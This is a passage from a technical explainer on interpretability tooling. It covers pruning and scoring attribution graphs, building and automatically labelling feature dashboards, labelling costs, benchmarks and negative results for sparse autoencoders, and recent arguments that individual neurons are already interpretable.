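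Prompt length is a tighter limit. With 100 active features per token, a prompt of 50 tokens has 5,000 feature nodes and needs about as many backward passes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 100,000 nodes, and a full matrix of their connections would take 40 GB at four bytes per entry. Users can cap the number of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe how to work within a limited number of passes by always expanding the nodes that currently seem to influence the output most.

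### Pruning

The full graph can have millions of edges, so the program next removes the least important ones. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other node, over paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In a small invented example, an output token receives 60% of its input from a Texas feature, 20% directly from the prompt token "Dallas" and 20% from an error node. The Texas feature receives 75% of its own input from "Dallas" and 25% from a second error node. The influences on the output are:

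- "Dallas": 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65
- Texas feature: 0.6
- first error node: 0.2
- second error node: 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

The program ranks the nodes and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default in Anthropic's version. Here it would keep "Dallas" and the Texas feature, which together account for 78%. It then prunes the remaining edges similarly, keeping about 98% of their influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges.

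How much to keep when pruning is a matter of judgement. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct input that does not come from errors, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. Pruned nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report the following graph sizes for one prompt about an acronym.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
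| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Other graphs stay much larger. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a typical reduction from 600–5,000 features to 200–700. Training a sparser transcoder would also shrink the graph, but Lindsey and colleagues found it better to rely partly on pruning. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have.

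### How much the graphs capture

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score. It is the share of all influence on the output that originates at prompt tokens instead of error nodes. In the invented example, it is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.2 + 0.15) = 65%. The completeness score is higher because non-error nodes supply 80% of the output token's direct input and 75% of the Texas feature's.

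Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 across GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their CLTs explained 70–80% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs. Draye and colleagues don't say which prompts they used for the scores, so the scores are hard to compare with Anthropic's. On one example prompt, Anthropic's 10-million-feature CLT for a small 18-layer research model had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

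Lower reconstruction error usually goes with a higher replacement score, but attempts to improve the score more directly have failed so far. Draye and colleagues got unstable results when they trained on the score itself. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders to preserve GPT-2's predictions, the predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

A harder test is to run the model on the CLT's predictions alone, without error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 18-layer model and their largest CLT for it, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

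Even an exact match doesn't prove that the CLT works the same way as the model, so researchers test graphs by changing features in the original model. Hanna and colleagues did this with a prompt asking Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They reversed and amplified those features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This repeated a result Anthropic had first found in its own models.

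Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for tracing effects between nearby layers than for estimating the exact size of effects across the whole model.

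### Limits

CLTs can hide intermediate steps. A feature that writes to nine layers, with a direction of length 1 in each, has a total length of √9 = 3 in the sparsity penalty, while nine separate features would have lengths adding up to 9. Training therefore favours early features that write far ahead, even if the model computes the result in stages. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, but the CLT graph did not show this interaction. Comparing the two types of graph on the same prompt is a useful check.

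Frozen attention is a more serious gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Newer tools address this by also decomposing attention. One from the OpenMOSS group, which Neuronpedia listed in 2026, also traces how attention patterns arise.

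Error nodes can completely hide what caused a behavior. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The training data covers unusual inputs like this poorly, but they are often the ones a safety team most needs to understand.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, which lead the model to decline. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, usually by comparing the prompt with a similar one on which they were active.

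Finally, people still do much of the interpretation, labeling features, grouping similar ones by hand and testing the result. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. At that rate, attribution graphs are better suited to investigating a few puzzling replies than to checking large numbers of them.

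## Building feature dashboards and automatic labels

Training gives each SAE or transcoder feature a direction and an index, such as feature 3 of 16,384, but no description of what it responds to. Researchers work that out from a feature dashboard, a page showing texts that activate the feature and a few statistics. A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models write most of the labels, which are short descriptions based on the same evidence.

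### What a dashboard shows

Most dashboards have five parts:

- the texts on which the feature is strongest, with the active tokens highlighted;
- examples from the rest of its range, down to the weakest activations;
- a histogram of how often each strength occurs;
- the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most;
- a label.

The list of promoted tokens comes from the weights alone. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token v by multiplying the residual stream with that token's output vector uᵥ. Apart from a final rescaling, a feature with direction d therefore changes the score of v directly by

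strength × (d · uᵥ).

The dashboard ranks tokens by d · uᵥ. This leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, so the list is usually more informative for features near the end of the model.

Neuronpedia has a dashboard for a feature at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that promotes "truth", "crux", "irony" and "answer", and is labeled "the key idea". The feature is active on 0.797% of the tokens in a dataset of 238,145 prompts, each 512 tokens long, or about 970,000 of 122 million tokens. The 20 strongest examples would cover only about one in 49,000 of these activations, so a dashboard also needs samples from the rest of the activation range.

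The dataset has to be large enough to contain examples of rare features. Neuronpedia's dashboards for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B use 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, or 4.7 million tokens. A feature that is active once in a million tokens would have about five examples there, compared with about 120 in a dataset of 120 million tokens.

The type of text also affects how many features activate. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced Delphi, an open-source labelling pipeline from the research group EleutherAI, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. When they ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of general web text, 15% of the features never activated, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

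### Collecting examples for millions of features

The arithmetic is cheap. Scoring a million features of Kimi K2 Thinking on 100 million tokens would take about two GPU-hours at the speed assumed in the training budget above. The harder part is finding the best examples for every feature and retrieving the text around them. Anthropic's 2024 pipeline works on 100 million tokens with stored activations:

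1. Each job takes one slice of the data and one group of features. For every feature, it keeps the K tokens with the highest strengths and 10 × K random tokens on which the feature is active.
2. A second set of jobs, split only by feature, merges these lists. If K is 2, and the strongest activations are 9.1 and 7.4 in one slice and 8.8 and 8.0 in another, the merged list is 9.1 and 8.8. The first step can't lose any of the K strongest activations overall, because each of them is also among the K strongest in its own slice.
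3. Another pass over the data copies the activations around each chosen token into a separate file for each group of features.
4. The last set of jobs reads these files, calculates how strongly each feature fires on the surrounding tokens, and writes the dashboards.

Anthropic added the third step because the chosen examples are scattered across the dataset. Suppose K is 10, the dataset has 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, and each job in the last step handles 1,000 features. A job needs 110,000 examples, and about two-thirds of all documents contain at least one. But it uses only about 2% of the activations, counting ten tokens of context on each side of an example. A dictionary of a million features would need 1,000 such jobs, each searching most of the dataset. The third step instead reads the dataset once and sorts the useful activations for all the jobs.

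Draye and colleagues use a single pass in CLT-Forge. Each worker keeps the encoder weights for its share of the features on a GPU and runs through about 10 million tokens. The worker stores whole sequences instead of single tokens, so the text around each token is available when the pass ends. It also prepares the labelling prompts and writes everything to its own database, which avoids creating millions of small files. The program then merges the databases.

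This takes little memory. Storing ten 64-token sequences for each of 131,072 features on one GPU would take about half a gigabyte, at six bytes per token for its ID and strength. But every worker has to read the full text stream, and the design keeps only the strongest sequences, so a team that wants weaker examples would have to add a random sample like Anthropic's.

Another method generates example texts instead of searching for them. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested this on 512 of an SAE's 131,000 features. The best of eight texts generated for each feature activated it in 89% of cases, and in 31% activated it more strongly than any text in a 10-million-token dataset. Generated texts could help with rare features, but they don't show how a feature behaves on ordinary text.

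Any of these pipelines can produce wrong activation strengths if it omits the special token that marks the start of a text. An ordinary word then takes the first position and gets the very large activation that occurs there. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed activations for an SAE on GPT-2. Their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it.

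### Writing a label

Delphi produces a label in three steps:

1. It selects 40 texts of 32 tokens on which the feature is active.
2. It puts them into a prompt, marks the active tokens and lists their strengths.
3. It asks a language model, Llama 3.1 70B in the original experiments, for a short description of what the examples have in common.

One sample case in the prompt marks the phrases "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" as active. The sample answer describes them as common idioms in text with a positive sentiment. Paulo and colleagues found that showing more examples improved labels slightly. Asking the model to reason step by step slowed labelling without significantly improving the labels.

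Neuronpedia often uses a shorter prompt. Its *np_acts-logits-general* recipe, which produced the label "the key idea", gives a small Gemini model 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations and the ten output tokens the feature promotes most. The model then writes the label.

### Scoring a label

To check a label, a second language model reads it and tries to predict where the feature is active. In simulation, the oldest method for language models, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. If the actual strengths on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and the predictions are 0, 0, 6 and 0, the correlation is 0.87.

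Delphi added tests that need less compute. In detection, the model uses the label to predict which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the model classifies whether they fit the label. Both tests mix active and inactive examples, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. In one comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51 on both.

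A label can score well on one test and badly on the other. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the model recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection because such verbs also appear in many texts where the feature is inactive. Across 81 labels, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

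### Costs per million features

Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that labelling a million features cost $200. Scoring was much more expensive. The table converts their estimates, which assume 100 examples per feature, to a million features.

| Scoring method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
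| Simulation, one token at a time | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

The $200 figure looks low. Forty examples of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per feature, not counting instructions. The scoring estimates for Llama imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, the examples alone would cost $435.

Costs vary widely in later projects. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the Delphi pipeline on 540 features and spent about $5 on labels and $45 on scores. At that rate, a million features would cost about $93,000. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, estimates $420 for judging 2,048 features, or about $205,000 per million. Judging only the features that recur in independently trained dictionaries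 would lower the $420 to $43, but would find fewer interpretable features and require training the extra dictionaries.

Chen tested a low-cost option, Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. At $0.042 per million input tokens, detection with Jev costs about $580 per million features, a tenth of the 2024 estimate for Llama.

The next table gives the estimated cost of a full run on a million features with ordinary language models. The estimates use Delphi's token counts for scoring and assume 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per label. The assumed prices per million tokens are $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output for a small model, and $3 and $15 for a large one.

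| Task | Input tokens per feature | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2,000 | $220 | $6,800 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $1,800 | $54,600 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $2,060 | $62,500 |
| All three | 38,600 | $4,080 | $123,900 |

Scoring accounts for about 95% of either total. Most of the scoring input is the same for every feature, so using a provider that charges less for repeated text would lower the bill. A team can also label every feature but score only a random sample. With the small model, running both tests on 1,000 features would cost about $4. That sample is large enough to estimate the average quality of the labels, but not to show whether any particular label is accurate.

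### Neuronpedia's database

Neuronpedia is an open-source platform that publishes dashboards for other groups' dictionaries. Its dashboards are based on SAE Vis, Callum McDougall's reproduction of Anthropic's design, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*.

The database groups features by dictionary. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* documentation gives the example name GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, which stands for the model GPT-2 Small, layer 9, the residual stream and the author Joseph Bloom. Adding a colon and a number to the SAE's name identifies one feature. SAEs that use the same method at different layers form an SAE set, and a release can contain several sets.

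Each feature has its own page and a machine-readable version of the same data. As Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains, a feature can have several labels, which users can vote on or add to, and some labels have scores. Users can also enter their own text to see where the feature activates.

In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed more than five terabytes of data and a search covering 50 million features and other vectors. Users can search the labels by meaning, but this can miss a feature with a bad label. They can also run a text through the model to find the features that respond most strongly, which works even for features without labels. Users can filter these results by layer or token. Neuronpedia saves the activations from these text searches so that it can show the results again without using a GPU.

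### Labels based on the strongest examples

A label based only on the strongest examples tends to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples all involved buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The label based on these examples scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the full range of activation strengths also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. A label that covered these too scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

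Weaker examples can also obscure a clear pattern. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. With examples from the whole range, the model produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. On average, however, sampling from the whole range gave better labels.

All labels became less accurate on weaker activations, and those based on the strongest examples lost the most accuracy. A test that uses only strong activations does not reveal this loss. For their labelling experiment, Delisle and Tan used up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. Neuronpedia's method still relies mainly on the strongest activations.

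### Labels that fit the wrong texts

Some labels are broader than the features they describe. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to match this label did not activate the feature at all, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

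Related features are especially hard to tell apart. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features with coffee-related labels on word categories chosen to match the labels. Four responded to every category, with no clear preference for their own. The test used isolated terms, so it may have missed differences that depend on context.

Ordinary detection tests rarely catch such errors. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of tokens, so a random inactive text is usually unrelated to the feature, and even a vague label is enough to rule it out. Delisle and Tan therefore also tested labels on texts where a similar feature was active but the target feature was not.

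Wider dictionaries need more precise labels. *FADE* (2025) found that a slightly inaccurate description might still activate a feature in a small SAE but fail in a larger one, where each feature covers a narrower concept. Its labels were significantly better than those on Neuronpedia at the time, and stronger language models wrote better labels.

Some labeling mistakes are purely technical. Neuronpedia's labels for a transcoder on Gemma 3 27B include a long transcript of the model's reasoning, the single letter "M", and a list of words beginning with "Shak". A program could reject most such labels by checking their length and format.

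An AI agent can also test labels and revise them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent write 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 that should not. The agent ran them through the model and revised the label up to four times. For one feature, it changed the label from technology and troubleshooting to informal French in that context.

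A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. With four revised labels, all as good as the original, one of them would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The case studies are therefore better evidence for the method than these percentages.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

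Chen found that some fuzzing tests can be passed without reading the label. Neuronpedia's stored tests for an SAE on GPT-2 use 17-token texts, and in 91% of the active examples the token with the highest activation is in the middle. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. If the marks on the inactive texts were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would fall to 0.880. A rule based only on the number of marked tokens does not depend on their positions, and its accuracy was 0.969.

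This doesn't prove that the language models used either shortcut. Chen also compared Jev's simulation scores on the stored texts with its scores on texts cut at random positions. The scores were generally lower on the randomly cut texts, but the features ranked similarly (correlation 0.73). A high score alone is thus weak evidence for a label. A useful check is to give the same model a label from a different feature. With these swapped labels, Jev's average score on the randomly cut texts fell from 0.331 to 0.013.

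### Labels and steering

Even an accurate description of the texts that activate a feature may not predict the effect of steering with it. Steering means adding the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that, when steered, made the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activated it had no simple pattern, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

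They therefore developed a separate intervention score. The model generates text with and without steering, and a second model estimates how probable the label is given each text. The score measures how much more probable the label is given the steered text. Because very strong steering can force almost any model into an obvious pattern, they compared features at the same steering strength, measured by the change in the model's output probabilities.

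Across the features tested, the fuzzing score and the intervention score had a slight negative correlation. The two scores used different labels, one based on activating texts and the other on the effects of steering. Many features that were hard to describe by their inputs had effects that were easy to describe. A team that plans to steer with a feature should therefore label it from steered text instead of relying on its dashboard label.

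The promoted tokens hint at a feature's effects with less compute, and they can help find texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used output-based descriptions to write prompts for features that had seemed dead. The prompts activated 62% of these features in residual-stream SAEs, but only 9% in SAEs on feed-forward blocks. Nearly three-quarters of the successes came from prompts with just a start marker and one other token, so these successes may reveal little about when the features activate in ordinary text.

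## Testing whether a trained dictionary is worth using

A dictionary with accurate labels can still leave out much of what the language model computes, so teams measure its reconstruction and feature quality. Even a dictionary that captures most of the computation may do no better than a linear probe on a team's task, so teams also compare the SAE with methods that need less compute on the same task.

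### Explained variance and added loss

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the spread of the activations around their average x̄:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

In Koriagin and colleagues' main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the highest explained variance was 72.0%, from an SAE with 128,000 features. Such a figure means little without L0, the number of active features per token. With 32,000 features, their BatchTopK SAE explained 68.0% of the variance with an L0 of 32, while a JumpReLU SAE explained 76.3% with an L0 of about 100. The extra active features may account for the whole difference. Explained variance also varies by layer, and the same design scored between 68.1% and 71.3% at three depths of the model. Massive activations can also inflate it.

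Explained variance gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary most, but the model may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. Researchers therefore also replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

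L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is its loss when the activation is set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. For example, if the three losses are 2.0, 2.24 and 12, the SAE recovers 97.6% of the loss.

The added loss looks worse when converted into training compute. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as its training compute C grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12 times as high, or 2.24 instead of 2.0. The SAE that recovers 97.6% of the loss therefore raises the model's loss as much as cutting its training compute by 90% would. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE had the same effect on GPT-4.

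### Feature absorption and stability

Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature replaces a general one on inputs where both should be active. Suppose an SAE has one feature for malware and another for ransomware. Both should be active on a text about ransomware, but the sparsity penalty is lower if only one is. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A ransomware feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation alone with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The malware feature then stays off on ransomware texts, and a detector that relies on it misses them.

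Reconstruction scores don't reveal absorption, because it leaves the rebuilt activation just as accurate. In Koriagin and colleagues' replay experiment, for example, absorption rose with buffer size at two of the three widths they checked, even though explained variance improved.

To test stability, a team trains the SAE again with a different random seed and checks whether each feature in the first dictionary has a counterpart in the second that points in nearly the same direction. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment, about 54% of randomly chosen features had no match. An unmatched feature may still describe something real, since two dictionaries can divide up the same concept differently. But a claim that the model has a particular feature is safer if the feature appears in more than one run.

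### SAEBench

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) has eight measures. It combines reconstruction, automatic label scores and absorption with task measures, which test what people can do with the features. The table describes the task measures.

| Task | What the researchers do | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on only a few SAE features | High accuracy, so the concept sits in a few features |
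| Spurious correlation removal | Train a job classifier on data where job and gender go together, then switch off gender features | The classifier relies on the job alone |
| Targeted perturbation | Switch off the features for one category | Only that category's classifier gets worse |
| Attribute editing | Change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country | Other facts about the city stay the same |
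| Unlearning | Suppress features linked to hazardous biology | The model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest |

Karvonen and colleagues applied the benchmark to more than 200 SAEs in eight designs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the tasks. The measures also differ in how much they respond to changes in training. In the replay experiment, sparse probing accuracy hardly changed with buffer size, so a team relying on it would not have noticed that its buffer was too small.

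None of these scores proves that a dictionary describes computation the model has learned, because some structure comes from the text itself and survives even in a network with random weights. Training a second SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model gives a baseline. If the second SAE matches the first on a score, that score is poor evidence that the first dictionary describes learned computation.

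### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested classifiers that detect harmful intent in user prompts, a task relevant to safety teams, on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in its training data and work well on new kinds of prompts.

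The SAE-based classifiers did worse than a linear probe on the raw activations, which was nearly perfect, including on new kinds of prompts. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap between the classifiers and the probe. The team moved effort away from basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one of its tools. The company released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and focused on conditions where SAE features might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. The baselines included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, all trained on raw activations.

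SAE probes beat the baselines on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many datasets, a method will win some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a toolkit of baselines alone with one that also included SAE probes, and found that adding the probes brought no consistent improvement. This comparison is more useful to a team deciding whether to train an SAE, because the team can already run the baselines with very little compute.

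### Rakuten's personal data detector

The main counterexample comes from a commercial deployment. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and Rakuten employees are among the authors.

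A detector for personal data in Rakuten's traffic classifies every token using layer 12 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one that answers users. Its training data was synthetic because privacy rules out training on customers' messages. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on English and Japanese text, then compared probes that read the SAE's features with probes that read the raw activations. The SAE probes found clearly more of the personal data in Rakuten's real traffic, but the two were closer on synthetic test data from the same source as the training data. More elaborate probes that combine tokens through attention also did worse than the SAE probes on real traffic, despite extensive tuning.

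Goodfire was surprised by the result and lists several ways in which its task differed from earlier ones.

| Condition | Earlier studies | Rakuten |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe classifies | Whole prompts, using each feature's highest strength | Single tokens |
| Language | English | English and Japanese |
| SAE width | Mostly 32 times the activation width | 8 times |
| Change from training to test data | Probably smaller | From synthetic text to customers' messages |

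Language probably explains part of the difference, because the SAE probes had no advantage on English-only synthetic data. The choice of classifier may also matter. Goodfire's best SAE probe was a random forest and its best raw probe used XGBoost, both of which split the data on one input at a time. That suits SAE features better because, unlike raw coordinates, they are meant to have individual meanings. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which can combine all the coordinates at once, but found it less accurate than the tree-based methods on this task.

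Goodfire's cost figures provide little evidence about the value of SAEs in particular. The detector was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 at comparable accuracy, but this saving comes from using a small model, so a raw activation probe would share it. A raw activation probe would also share most of the gain over prompting Llama-3.1-8B directly. Prompting scored 51% on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, while the SAE probe scored 96%. At this width, the SAE adds about 134 million multiplications per token, less than 2% of what the 8-billion-parameter model needs.

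Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, as a stronger baseline. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when covering half the item was enough. Goodfire argues that a team can add new probes without retraining or disturbing the old ones. That is a good reason to prefer probes to a fine-tuned model when the list of things to detect keeps growing, but it also applies to probes on raw activations.

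### Discovery instead of classification

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but argue that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. If someone has labelled examples of harmful prompts, they already know the concept, and a probe can use every coordinate of the activation to find it. But someone who wants to know why some headlines attract more clicks than others has no concept to label.

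*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) describes a tool for this second kind of problem. It trains an SAE on embeddings (numerical representations) of the texts, selects the features that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as competing methods, and it used far less computation than those that rely on a language model throughout. Because the SAE is trained on text embeddings, the result supports using SAEs to analyse documents more directly than it supports using them to analyse the inner workings of a chatbot.

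Evidence from inside language models is harder to score. The "can't answer" features that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a good example of a discovery, since few people would have thought to train a probe for them. Google DeepMind's team also found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing accidental patterns in poor datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods that didn't use an SAE. A discovery claim therefore needs a baseline too, such as a language model that reads the same texts and proposes patterns.

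### The claim that neurons are already interpretable

All of this assumes that researchers need a dictionary because the model's own neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons mostly don't. He had helped establish the view that they do, using a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. He now thinks that neuron detects a V shape found in both.

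Neurons in most current language models multiply two weighted sums of the input x, after passing one of them through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU maps most negative values to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the neuron's output a can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and assesses them separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

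Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also warns that the percentages depend on how closely an analyst examines weak activations and what the analyst counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages.

Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI found 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The newsletter thezvi notes that this figure is not directly comparable with the newer 90%, since it was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL. Sampling alone gives the 70% figure a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the change in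 tools and criteria adds uncertainty that nobody has measured.

If the claim holds, teams could skip SAE training, along with its dead features, reconstruction error and differences between seeds. They would still need to label the neurons. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. Labelling and scoring them all would cost about $13,000 at the small-model rates estimated earlier. Capturing activations would be harder, because each layer has five times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, and the neurons are inside the feed-forward block, which many capture tools don't cover.

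### Tests of the claim

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits. The technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

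Under the scaling law assumed above, a loss only 2.9% higher corresponds to a model trained with about 56% of the compute. This drop in compute is still far smaller than the one for OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4, although the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. The predictions were 95% accurate when the alternatives were random texts, which made the test easier. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. They also found some genuinely polysemantic neurons, so their claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests.

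In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons by their outputs instead of by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one asking who wrote the Gospel of John. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, so reading one neuron seldom explains a whole answer.

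*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the sparsity holds in other models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the three other dense families tested.

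These results show that the whole computation is much less compact than the 92.2% figure suggests. A 50-token prompt in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve about 14 million neuron activations, compared with 5,000 feature nodes in the earlier transcoder example. The transcoder graph is smaller partly because it leaves so much of the computation to its error nodes, and a neuron graph of one behaviour could drop most of the neurons. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had not pruned the shared expert, which processes every token. When the shared expert is counted, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

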